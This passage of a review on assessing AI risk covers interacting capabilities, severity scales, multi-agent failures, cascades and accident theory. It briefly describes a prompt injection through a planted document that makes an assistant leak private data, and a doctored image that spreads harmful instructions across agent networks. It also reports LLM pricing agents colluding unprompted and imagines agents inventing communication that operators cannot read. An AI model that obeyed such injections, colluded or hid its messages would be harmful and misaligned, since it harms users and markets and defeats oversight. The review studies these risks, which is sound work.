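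Pairs can also look safe when a larger combination is dangerous. The triage model can instruct the pharmacy program, which can change prescriptions, but this may do little harm while a pharmacist checks every prescription before handing out the drug. If the hospital later replaces that check with an automatic dispenser, a wrong instruction can reach the patient. Even an assessor who was right about the pair before the change would need to study it again.

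Capabilities also tend to improve together, so raising one at a time is less realistic. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) give the example that a model good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. They report that most current AI risk models nevertheless treat such quantities as independent, and that this is rarely justified. Modelling the dependence does not always help, though, because it requires further estimates, which may be uncertain enough to cancel out the benefit.

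### Models combined with tools and access

Real AI systems already have combinations of this kind. Wisakanto and colleagues give an example based on a failure that Bryan and colleagues described for Microsoft in 2025. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions where an AI assistant can add it to its reference material. The assistant later retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question and sends private data to an outsider. This leak requires the assistant to be able both to take in outside documents and to send messages. If it could not send messages, the planted document might still cause a wrong answer. A review of either feature alone could therefore miss the leak.

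Biological design tools are another example. Bengio and colleagues found that general-purpose agents can now operate them. The specialised tool provides an ability that the language model may lack, and the language model makes the tool easier to use.

Both cases are good evidence that a combination can make harm possible in a way that its parts alone do not, but neither measures the added risk. To measure that risk, researchers would have to compare people who had the language model alone, the specialised tool alone, both, or neither. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues varied only access to language models.

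### How a harm spreads

The shared error at the ten hospitals does not fit easily into the matrix, because the matrix pairs different aspects of one system and this error comes from the same aspect of the same model in ten places. To find it, assessors need what Wisakanto and colleagues call "propagation operators", which are 26 named ways, in seven categories, that a harm can grow or change between one step of a path and the next. Assessors go through the list for each scenario and write a new scenario for every operator that applies.

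| Operator | Meaning | Example at the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Small harms add up over time | Each wrong rating costs a patient a few hours, and there are hundreds of them |
| Accrual | An event that is unlikely in the short term becomes likely over a longer period | A failure with a 3% chance each year has a 14% chance over five years |
| Correlation | Many users or copies of a system make related decisions | All ten hospitals mistake sepsis for influenza in the same week |
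| Compounding | Harm appears only when another problem occurs too | A wrong rating does damage only when the department is full |
| Entrainment | People come to depend on the system and keep using it | New nurses never learn to judge urgency without the model |
| Realignment | An attempt to correct the system creates a new fault | Retraining on sepsis makes the model underrate strokes |

Operators can occur in sequence. In a health-care example from Wisakanto and colleagues, a diagnostic system is biased against one group of patients. Other providers adopt similar models, so the same group is disadvantaged across providers. Medical practice then adapts to rely on these systems, and public health suffers. The example uses "accrual" for small harms that add up, but the operator table calls this "accumulation". Assessors should distinguish the two because accrual makes an event more likely,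 while accumulation makes the total harm more severe.

These operators involve no calculation, unlike operators in mathematics, which turn one quantity into another. An assessor who selects "correlation" still has to work out whether a regional failure becomes twice or twenty times as likely. Wisakanto and colleagues would ideally use a validated simulation for this, but they acknowledge that for effects on society, assessors usually have to rely on structured expert judgement, supported by evidence such as similar past events.

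The list also mixes different kinds of items. "Malfunction" and "targeted misuse" describe how a harm starts, while "economic effect" describes where it ends up. "Correlation" and "entrainment" come closer to describing how it spreads. This matters little in a checklist, but an assessor who has ticked "economic effect" has not yet explained how a hospital's error reaches the economy.

Assessors can choose among eleven versions of the assessment, depending on their time and expertise. Four include neither the matrix nor the operators, and the recommended standard version includes the matrix but not the operators. A hospital using the standard version could fill in every cell and still miss the week in which all ten hospitals are wrong at once. The affordance "speed and scale" might lead somebody to think of it, but only the operator "correlation" describes it directly. The operators seem too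 important to be optional for a model that many organisations share.

### Levels of severity, likelihood and risk

Assessors rate the severity of each scenario on a six-level scale that covers deaths, money, jobs, international conflict, social disorder and environmental damage.

| Severity level | Name | Deaths, at least | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad crash involving several cars |
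| 2 | Tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3 | Severe | 700 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

The boundaries come from multiplying successive numbers in the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Before rounding, the first three boundaries are 21, 21 × 34 = 714 and 714 × 55 = 39,270. The levels get wider towards the top, from a factor of about 20 at level 1 to more than 140 at level 5, because Wisakanto and colleagues expect harms from AI to cascade through society to very different scales.

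The published scale seems to contain two mistakes. Most of its financial thresholds treat one death as equivalent to $10 million, so level 4 should start at $400 billion, but the table has $40 billion. An assessor who measured the same harm in money and in deaths could therefore arrive at different levels. The other apparent mistake is in the unemployment thresholds, where level 5 starts at 15,000 people out of work for a year, far fewer than the 12 million for level 4.

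The likelihood scale has nine levels. Level 8 covers probabilities above 1 in 10, level 7 those between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and so on by factors of ten down to level 1, which ends at 1 in 100 million. Level 0 covers only probabilities below 1 in a trillion, so no level covers those between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million. Each level has everyday examples to help assessors, since few people have an instinct for such small numbers, but some examples are at the wrong level. For instance, throwing two sixes with two dice three times in a row is listed under level 6, which ends at 1 in 1,000. The probability is (1/36)³, or 1 in 46,656, which belongs in level 4.

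Assessors in a team make their estimates separately. They then compare their reasoning wherever the estimates differ greatly, and use the highest estimate that remains. They must record their evidence and assumptions for every scenario. For example, if a red team got past a safety filter in 30% of its attempts, an assessor could use that figure as partial evidence for one step, after considering how closely the test resembled real use.

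The spreadsheet then converts each pair of levels into a single risk level from 0 to 9. Part of the conversion table looks like this.

| Likelihood level | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (above 1 in 10) | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 7 (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Elsewhere in the table, a severity of 6 with a likelihood of 1 gives a risk level of 6, the same as a severity of 3 with a likelihood of 7. At the bottom of each score's range, the expected deaths are similar, at 5 (500 million × 1/100,000,000) and 7 (700 × 1/100). Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by damage applies here too, since a remote threat to civilisation gets the same number as a much more likely regional disaster. A separate grid shows how many scenarios have each combination of severity and likelihood, so a reader can still distinguish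 the two kinds of risk.

#### Separate results for interactions

The final report card shows risk levels separately for first-order scenarios, which come from single aspects, and second-order scenarios, which come from pairs of aspects. Within each kind, scenarios that use propagation operators have their own columns.

The pharmacy example shows why this is useful. Suppose the harm is one death. With only one of the two features, the yearly risk was 0.002 or 0.003, which gives a likelihood of 6 and a risk level of 3. With both, it was 0.020, which gives a likelihood of 7 and a risk level of 4. The hospital can see that the combination raises the risk level, and can lower it by disconnecting the two programs while keeping both.

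But the levels are so broad that they can also hide an interaction. In the Bayesian network for the ten hospitals, the probability of ambulances going to full departments in a given week was 0.031, about nineteen times the 0.0016 expected if the hospitals' errors had been independent. If the weeks are treated as independent, the chance of this happening at least once in a year is 81% with the shared fault and 8% without it, so the fault raises the likelihood from level 7 to level 8. However, if the misdirected ambulances cause a few deaths, the risk level on the report card is 4 in both cases.

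### Using the highest scenario for a whole group

Assessors usually write several scenarios for each group of aspects, and the report card shows only the highest risk level among them. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this rule because an average would let less serious scenarios dilute the worst one. A developer should worry about one scenario at risk level 8 even if nine others are at level 2.

The rule works less well for a group of many similar scenarios. Suppose a group has ten independent scenarios, each with a 1% probability. The probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Because 1% is exactly the boundary between levels 6 and 7, small differences in the scenarios' probabilities can determine whether the group's likelihood level differs from that of a single scenario.

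| Scenarios | Probability of each | Likelihood level of each | Probability of at least one | Likelihood level of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 6 | 8.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 1% | 6 or 7 | 9.6% | 7 |
| 11 | 1% | 6 or 7 | 10.5% | 8 |
| 100 | 0.09% | 5 | 8.6% | 7 |

If each of the ten scenarios has a 0.9% probability and would cause harm of severity 3, the report card shows a risk level of 5, although the group as a whole belongs at 6. With a hundred scenarios at 0.09%, it shows 4 instead of 6. Careful assessors can make this worse by splitting one broad scenario into ten narrow ones. Each is less likely, so the reported maximum may fall even though the system is as dangerous as before.

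The scenarios may not be independent. If all ten happen together or not at all, the probability that at least one happens is 1%, and the maximum gives the right likelihood. But the harms then add up. If each scenario causes five deaths, the total is 50, which raises the severity from 1 to 2. The rule can therefore understate the likelihood of independent scenarios and the severity of linked ones. It is safe when one scenario is much worse than all the rest combined, or when several entries describe the same event.

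The grid of all scenarios also helps here, and PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* instructs assessors to review it together with the report card. If ten scenarios are at likelihood level 7, their combined risk is higher than that of any one of them, unless they always occur together. But the levels are too broad to show precisely how much higher. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one happens could be anything from 9.6% to 65%.

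Assessors could make a simple improvement by reporting the sum of the probabilities as well as the maximum. The probability that at least one scenario happens is between the maximum and the sum, regardless of how the scenarios are related. For ten scenarios at 1% each, it is between 1% and 10%. If both ends of this range led to the same decision, the assessors would not need to study how the scenarios depend on one another.

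Users of the framework can also group the scenarios by the part of society they threaten. The six default categories are social trust, the economy, critical infrastructure, government, the environment and public health. A ministry could then see that scenarios from several groups of aspects all threaten its hospitals. It would still have to consider how many such scenarios there are and whether they could happen together.

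### How far to trust the results

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are subjective and may not be perfectly reproducible. People find it hard to tell one very low probability from another, and there is almost no data for checking forecasts of events that have never happened. The examples in the spreadsheet can help assessors imagine risks, but can also narrow what they imagine. A thorough assessment takes a lot of time and needs experts from several fields, and AI companies may withhold the details they need. The assessors also have to be honest and have no financial reason to prefer a low result. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* adds that rapid advances in AI may soon make an assessment out of date.

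Wisakanto and colleagues defend the framework by arguing that it is better to cover many paths roughly than to study a few precisely. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They add that written assumptions give critics something definite to dispute, and that waiting for evidence of a new danger means neglecting it in the meantime. These are good reasons to use the framework to look for risks. It is useful for a hospital manager to learn that the ambulance service relies on the triage ratings, even if nobody can say whether the resulting risk is 1% or 5%.

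This defence is weaker when the framework is used to approve a system. One of the project's stated goals is to let assessors judge a system against established safety thresholds. However, Jackson and colleagues report the concern that methods based on a selection of scenarios may give only a lower bound on risk. They consider such estimates useful for comparing safeguards but less suitable for setting thresholds or showing that a system is safe. A low result could mean that the system is safe or that the assessors missed dangerous scenarios. Using the highest estimate from a team does not solve this, because the team will not have estimated the risk from scenarios that nobody wrote down.

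So far, there is little independent evidence of how well the framework works. Wisakanto and colleagues themselves report that the experts who reviewed it during development liked how it breaks scenarios into steps and records uncertainty, and asked for exercises to train assessors' judgement. In their comparison of nine assessment methods, they rate probabilistic risk assessment high on seven of nine criteria and low on objectivity. Jackson and colleagues call the framework robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of that paper's eleven authors. Bengio and colleagues cite it, but a citation does not show that its results are accurate. The spreadsheet on the PRA for AI website is a test version from November 2024, and the site lists a detailed case study of a large AI model as a planned update.

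Jackson and colleagues suggest some partial checks for risk models that nobody can compare with real disasters. One is to vary an uncertain estimate and see how much the result changes. If it barely changes, an error in that estimate may matter less. But this check can be misleading with the maximum rule. Suppose one scenario has a probability of 1% and nine others of the same severity have a probability of 0.2% each. Raising the nine to 0.9% leaves the maximum at 1%, so the report card looks stable. If the scenarios are independent, though, the chance that at least one happens has risen from 2.8% to 8.7%. An assessor using this check should therefore apply it to the combined probability.

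## Failures that arise between AI systems and what depends on them

An assessor who ticks "correlation" or "compounding" on a checklist still has to work out how harm spreads from one system to another. A group of AI agents may behave in ways that none of them does alone. An error may pass from a model into the products built on it, and then into the organisations that use them. Many users may depend on the same few models, so that one fault or outage affects them all at once.

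### Three mechanisms

Collective behaviour arises when agents respond to one another. Suppose ten hospitals each have an AI agent that hires temporary nurses from a regional pool of 30. On a busy evening, every hospital needs three. Each agent would book three if tested without rivals, but now it notices the others booking early, so it books early too and takes five to be safe. Six hospitals get all 30 nurses and the other four get none.

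In a cascade, one component misinterprets what another passes to it. Suppose a software company sells the triage model to the hospitals with a filter that deletes uncertain remarks, because nurses had complained about too many warnings. The model correctly writes "possible sepsis", and the filter deletes it as intended. The hospital's software then treats the missing warning as low urgency, and the ambulance service treats low urgency as a sign that the hospital has spare room.

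Dependence on a few models can cause harm even without any exchange of patients or messages between users. Suppose ten hospitals use the same triage model, and each emergency department can treat 100 patients a day with it and 80 without it. If one hospital loses the model, its 20 extra patients can go to the other nine, which take about two each. If the model's supplier has an outage, all ten hospitals lose it at once and 200 patients have nowhere to go. Each hospital's records might show one outage a year in both cases.

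| Mechanism | How harm arises | What a test of one model misses | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective behaviour | Agents observe one another, adjust, and settle into a harmful pattern | The adjustment, because there is nobody to adjust to | Changing who interacts, or what they can observe |
| Cascade | A component produces a misleading output, the next one relies on it, and somebody acts on the result | What later components do with the output | Checking or cutting a link |
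| Dependence | Many users adopt one model, a fault reaches them all, and they need the same backup at once | How many others use the model, and what they would fall back on | Other suppliers, or a backup that works without AI |

A failure can involve more than one mechanism. In the week of the shared error, the hospitals' ratings were all wrong at once because the hospitals depended on one model, and the error then cascaded to the ambulance service.

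### A taxonomy of multi-agent risk

The most detailed classification of such failures comes from Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way from a single AI system, which is close to applying the separability test. They then distinguish three failure modes by what the agents want and what people want from them:

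- Miscoordination: the agents have the same goal but choose actions that do not fit together.
- Conflict: the agents have different goals and reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any.
- Collusion: the agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

The right remedy depends on whether a failure is miscoordination or conflict. If a regional authority ran all ten nurse-booking agents with the single goal of treating patients quickly, the shortage at four hospitals would be miscoordination, and letting the agents tell each other what they needed would probably solve it. If each agent works only for its own hospital, the same shortage is a conflict. The agents then have a reason to exaggerate their needs, so letting them communicate might not help. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models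 get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents may be better at pursuing goals that clash with what people want.

Their seven risk factors are conditions that can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents or their connections changes how the whole group behaves.
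- Selection pressures: training, or the choices of developers and users, favours undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops or become unpredictable.
- Commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats.
- Emergent agency: a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents make new kinds of attack possible.

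The three failure modes, miscoordination, conflict and collusion, best describe collective behaviour. They do not fit ten copies of a triage model that all misread sepsis, because the copies have no goals towards one another. Hammond and colleagues cover such cases under network effects, one of their risk factors, which includes both the spread of errors and the shared failures of similar models. They say the factors overlap and the list may be incomplete. They illustrate the taxonomy with 13 case studies but do not estimate how likely any of the failures is.

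### Groups that behave differently from their members

In one of those case studies, an experiment on miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, which require drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which they took to require moving left. A vision model described road scenes to both. The trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the special training. Each model would probably have passed a test on the rules it had learned. The experiment is small, it uses models that are now very old, and few roads mix the two conventions. But it shows that training can make an agent better by its own standard while making the pair much worse at coordinating.

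A pricing experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2025) provides more evidence. Two AI agents repeatedly set prices for competing products. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which repeats the design, the agents cannot send each other messages. Each chooses a price, sees the market result, and carries its plans into the next round. The GPT-4 agents soon charged more than the competitive price (*AI Agent Observability in Finance*, 2026), although nobody had told them to coordinate. Small changes in the wording of their instructions raised or lowered prices.

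Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, examined whether collusion would survive in a less uniform market. They used agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and instructed some ("patient" agents) to maximise long-term profit and others to maximise only short-term profit. The competitive level is the price at which no seller could gain by changing its own price for a single round.

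| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simpler learning program | 2% or 8%, depending on whether the program keeps learning |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
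| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

In preliminary checks, the agents came within 5% of the best price for a monopolist and of the competitive price in a one-round market. These results show that the agents can price competently, but not how two patient agents behave over many rounds.

Collusion between agents was not inevitable, since most differences between sellers weakened it and it did not last with five sellers. Making one seller patient raises prices by 10 points and making both patient raises them by 22, so the interaction contrast introduced earlier is only 22 − 10 − 10 + 0 = 2 points. The effect of the number of sellers is much harder to extrapolate, since a third patient agent raised prices further and a fourth brought them down sharply.

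Keppo and colleagues did not try to establish why the agents colluded, and their market is highly simplified. The main findings held with a different model, GPT-5-mini, whose agents also responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Reading the agents' written reasoning would be a less reliable safeguard. In one experiment in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level.

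Agents that can talk to each other may collude more openly. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which one of three sellers tried a higher price and the others quickly followed. In another, the agents agreed from the start to fix prices. Neither group's instructions mentioned cooperation. Groups of agents can also make a market work less well without colluding. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post offers, and human traders usually end up near the competitive price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that AI agents reach it less reliably than people.

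The nurse pool resembles a different kind of experiment, in which agents share a resource they can use up. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, summarise such an experiment by Piatti and colleagues, which compared 15 models. Even the best models sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs, and the smaller ones usually exhausted it within the first few rounds. The best models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which are far behind the models of late 2026, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

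### Errors that pass from one system to the next

Hammond and colleagues also tested what happens to facts when AI systems rewrite each other's work. They took 100 news articles, had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each, and had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite each article in different styles. At first, GPT-3.5 could answer about 96% of the questions from the text. After eight rewrites, it could answer fewer than 60%.

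If each rewrite loses the same share of the remaining facts, that share is about 6%, because 0.96 × 0.943⁸ ≈ 0.60. A test of one rewrite would find a drop of only five or six points, but a tester who knew there would be eight rewrites could predict the total loss by compounding the loss from one. This cascade is closer to a long chain than to a true interaction, provided a garbled text doesn't make the next rewrite worse.

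Deliberate attacks can spread much faster because each compromised agent passes them on to others. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Gu and others in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at every step, it would take about ten steps to reach a thousand agents and about twenty to reach a million. Testing a single agent could show that the image compromises it, but the damage depends on how many other agents it communicates with.

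In ordinary work, how a group of agents is organised affects how far errors spread. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group across 260 configurations. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, and gave single agents and groups the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis, a group with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A 70% drop would mean solving 15 tasks in 100 instead of 50.

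When agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, errors in the record of their work increased by a factor of 17.2. With a coordinator who checked, the factor was 4.4. These factors apply to errors in the record, not to wrong final answers, since a group cannot fail even twice as often as a single agent that fails at 55% of tasks. The groups may also have done poorly on planning partly because the fixed budget left each member with less computing. Kim, Gu and colleagues could predict the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but their model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

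Some apparent effects of putting agents together disappear when researchers repeat the test. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) tests two ways for agents to share what they have learned, such as that a flight has sold out, while doing customer-service tasks. Sharing had no detectable effect. In the first run, one of the two designs beat the other by 18 percentage points, a difference that would normally count as statistically significant. In the second run, with a different random seed, the same design did 3 points worse. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from sharing, but the reversal is a good reason to distrust results from a single run of any experiment on groups of agents.

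### Auditing the cascade itself

Most AI products combine a model with other components. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that auditors should examine how these components affect one another, which they call the cascade. In their example, an employee tells their company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. The language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report on an employee who may only have had a bad day.

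Current audits could miss this problem. An audit of the model would find that it responds sensibly to a crisis. An audit of a single component, such as the outside service, usually holds the others fixed. An audit of the finished chatbot might reveal the exaggerated response but not its source, and could miss the exaggeration altogether if the test messages never triggered the outside service.

Neumann and Singh describe the cascade in two ways. The component cascade is the set of technical parts that add information, change the model's behaviour, adapt it to the user, block content or alter its presentation. The stakeholder cascade is the set of organisations that control those parts, each of which can usually see and change only its own. In the case of the deleted sepsis warning, the model's developer would see a correct remark, the hospital would see no remark, and the ambulance service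 would see an empty department. Opening the model to inspection would not solve this, because the filter belongs to someone else.

They recommend methods that trace data and changes as they pass from one component to another. This is harder when AI agents choose their tools as they work, because the chain of components may differ each time. Openness also has a drawback, because publishing a safety filter's instructions may help people get round it.

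Neumann and Singh's argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often cascades cause harm or test the kind of audit they propose. A realistic test of the whole product may be enough for a hospital that only needs to decide whether to switch it off. But such a test covers only what the tester considers part of the product, and a hospital would probably leave out the ambulance service. An audit of the cascade is also more useful for deciding who should fix the fault.

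### Many users, few models

Hammond and colleagues expect many AI agents to run on a small number of similar models, because only well-funded companies can afford to build the best ones. A fault or security weakness in one of these models could then affect products that seem unrelated. They also note that new developers have produced strong models more cheaply, which works against this concentration. But adding developers would reduce the risk less than it would if their models failed independently, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

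A shared supplier can also connect competitors who never communicate. Darius and colleagues describe the US case against RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords. The landlords allegedly kept rents high without an explicit agreement by supplying sensitive data and following the recommendations. RealPage reportedly had up to 80% of some parts of the market. Testing the software for one landlord might have shown only that it was good at setting profitable rents.

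The experiments provide mixed evidence for diversity, the obvious remedy. In the study by Keppo and colleagues, pairing different kinds of pricing program largely prevented collusion, while pairing a larger and a smaller model hardly reduced it. A buyer who wants diversity therefore needs more than another size of the same product. In the driving experiment, however, agents with different training were the ones that failed. If the ten hospitals bought ten different triage models, they would be less likely to fail together, but an "urgent" rating might mean something different at each, and the ambulance service would find the ratings harder to compare. The hospitals would have to agree on what each rating means before diversity could make them safer.

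### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Automated trading programs helped disrupt the US stock market long before general-purpose AI. On 6 May 2010, the market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to Hammond and colleagues, trading volume was almost eight times its level at the same time the day before, largely because of high-frequency trading programs. Later studies concluded that these programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it.

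A simplified calculation shows how programs that look harmless separately can amplify a fall. Suppose some outside event lowers a share price by 1%, and each program responds to any fall of 1% by selling enough to lower the price by another 0.08%. With n programs, each round of selling is k = 0.08n times as large as the one before. The total fall in per cent is

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k), if k is less than 1.

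| Programs | Fall predicted by adding up tests of one program | Fall when all of them respond to each other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09% | 1.09% |
| 5 | 1.43% | 1.67% |
| 10 | 1.87% | 5% |
| 12 | 2.04% | 25% |
| 13 | 2.13% | No limit until something interrupts the loop |

A regulator who tested each program separately would approve the thirteenth as readily as the first. Real markets are more complicated because buyers step in when shares look cheap and exchanges can suspend trading, as they did in 2010. People also have little chance to intervene when programs complete many rounds of selling before anyone has read the first price.

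The 2010 crash is good evidence that interacting programs can amplify a disturbance. It is weaker evidence about modern AI, which can reason about other agents and might either stop selling earlier or find new ways to profit from the panic. Modern agents have been involved in at least one serious incident, the Hugging Face attack that Hiscott and colleagues describe, but those agents cooperated, whereas the trading programs had no common plan.

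### Scenarios for electricity and welfare

Where AI agents do not yet interact on a large scale, researchers have to rely on scenarios. Darius and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS developed Agentology, a diagram language for such scenarios. Its structure diagrams use different symbols for people, programs that always respond in the same way, and programs whose responses vary. Different lines represent passing on information, two-way communication, and coordination through a change in the surroundings. Its process diagrams use solid arrows for the order of events and dashed arrows for feedback, with individual agents at the bottom and the group's behaviour above.

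Unlike an event tree, these diagrams can include loops. But they do not show how strong a loop is, so a diagram of the trading programs would look much the same with five programs as with thirteen.

The first scenario is a future electricity grid in which AI agents run household appliances, trade power and balance the network. A favourable weather forecast leads some trading agents to buy. The price rises, and agents that follow trends buy too. Industry news reports the rise, and other agents buy in response, until the price has little to do with the cost of electricity and collapses. In later versions, agents learn to keep prices high together, and some send misleading signals to exploit others. Agents may also develop ways of communicating that human operators cannot read, making it harder to diagnose a fault before it spreads and causes a blackout.

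In the second scenario, one authority's AI labels an applicant for welfare benefits "high risk", perhaps because of their postcode. Other authorities receive the label without the reasons for it, and their agents treat it as a fact. When a second system reaches the same conclusion from the same data, officials take this as confirmation.

An example shows how large that mistake can be. Suppose 2% of applicants commit fraud, and a "high risk" label is ten times as likely for a fraudster as for an honest applicant. The probability of fraud is about 17% after one label and would be about 67% after two independent labels. But if the second system only repeated the first, the probability is still 17%, and about five out of six people with both labels are honest.

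These scenarios are hypothetical. Darius and colleagues assume the agents in their grid, and they describe the welfare analysis as prospective because, as far as they know, nobody yet uses interacting agents in that field. The welfare scenario is partly based on fact. The Dutch government's SyRI system produced risk labels that it could pass to other authorities, and the government used it only in poor neighbourhoods. But SyRI was not a group of AI agents, so it supports the early steps of the scenario much better than the later ones. A grid operator or welfare office could use the scenarios to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how likely a failure is.

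### Artificial laboratories and human safeguards

Sceptics can reasonably object that laboratory agents operate in a very simple setting. The agents often run on identical models, have only a few possible actions, and face no regulators or angry customers. Real institutions also dampen failures. Exchanges halt trading, nurses question odd ratings, and managers notice when a supplier's prices look wrong.

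Some evidence suggests that changing the conditions in which AI systems interact can reduce these failures. Collusion weakened considerably when Keppo and colleagues made their market less uniform. In the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, a coordinator greatly reduced the build-up of errors. In a simulated auction described in the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, regulatory oversight reduced collusion between sellers. The survey also reports that most evidence on how trading agents affect markets comes from simulations, and that few studies cover agents trading together in a live market.

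The objection does not eliminate the risk, however. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and others, which found that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations raised profit margins only where all local competitors used them. This agrees with the laboratory finding that similarity helps collusion. The Flash Crash happened in a regulated market full of human professionals. Pressure from an authority figure can also increase collusion, as it did in the same auction where oversight reduced it.

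Human safeguards work best when people can see the failure, have time to respond and do not rely on the system that has failed. An outage at the ten hospitals would be obvious within minutes, and nurses could go back to judging urgency themselves. A week of wrong ratings would be much harder to notice. An ambulance dispatcher who phones the departments might still find out that they are full. If the ambulance service replaced that dispatcher with an AI agent that reads only the ratings, it would remove this safeguard, and no test of the triage model would show that it was gone.

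The experiments are therefore better evidence of which conditions are dangerous than of how often failures will happen. Hospitals can partly make up for this by testing their own arrangements. For example, they could switch the model off for an hour during a planned exercise to see whether the departments cope. Hammond and colleagues also suggest that regulators might control the timing of model updates for the most important systems. If three of the ten hospitals received each new version a week before the others, an error in detecting sepsis would at first affect only three departments, and comparing them with the other seven might reveal it.

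## Methods that look for unsafe control and ordinary variation

Comparing hospitals after a staggered update can expose a fault in the triage model, but some accidents happen even when no component is faulty. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander this way. As it descended, its legs unfolded and their sensors briefly gave false signals, as engineers would expect. The software took the signals to mean that the craft had landed and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the legs, software and engines all worked as specified. The designers had not allowed for how the legs would affect the software.

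An analyst who looks only for parts that might fail would miss this kind of accident. Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) instead look for unsafe commands and missing feedback. Those using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) look for ordinary variations in several activities that could combine to cause harm.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Chin's distinction between linear and non-linear risks is based on a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures there. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four separately. When all four interacted, the instruments gave correct but misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half of the reactor core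 melted.

Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it is an inescapable, though rare, result of how certain systems are built. The interactions in these systems are complex, meaning that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that they have so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, because people can understand why it broke even if they cannot stop the flood. A university is complex, but it is loosely coupled because another lecturer can replace one who is absent. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow puts hospitals in the same group.

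In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserves the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone tried hard to be safe but two or more failures interacted unexpectedly. Fukushima does not qualify, because the plant's owner later admitted to ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. The Mars Polar Lander does not fit well either, because no part of it failed.

Perrow concluded that society should redesign, sharply reduce or abandon systems that could kill hundreds of people at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took Three Mile Island as support for probabilistic risk assessment. The two views are partly compatible. An analyst can model a combination of failures once somebody has thought of it, but that is little help to an operator who faces it for the first time.

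### Leveson's reply

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely. But she and her colleagues reject the idea that some industries are bound to have them. Perrow's chart puts nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, yet none has ever detonated by accident, while mining ranks much lower and has always been dangerous. They think risk depends on how engineers design a particular system. Air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time.

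Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that the many near misses with nuclear weapons could show either good defences or good luck, so the record doesn't settle the dispute. Their point about design is stronger because it gives engineers an alternative to abandoning the system.

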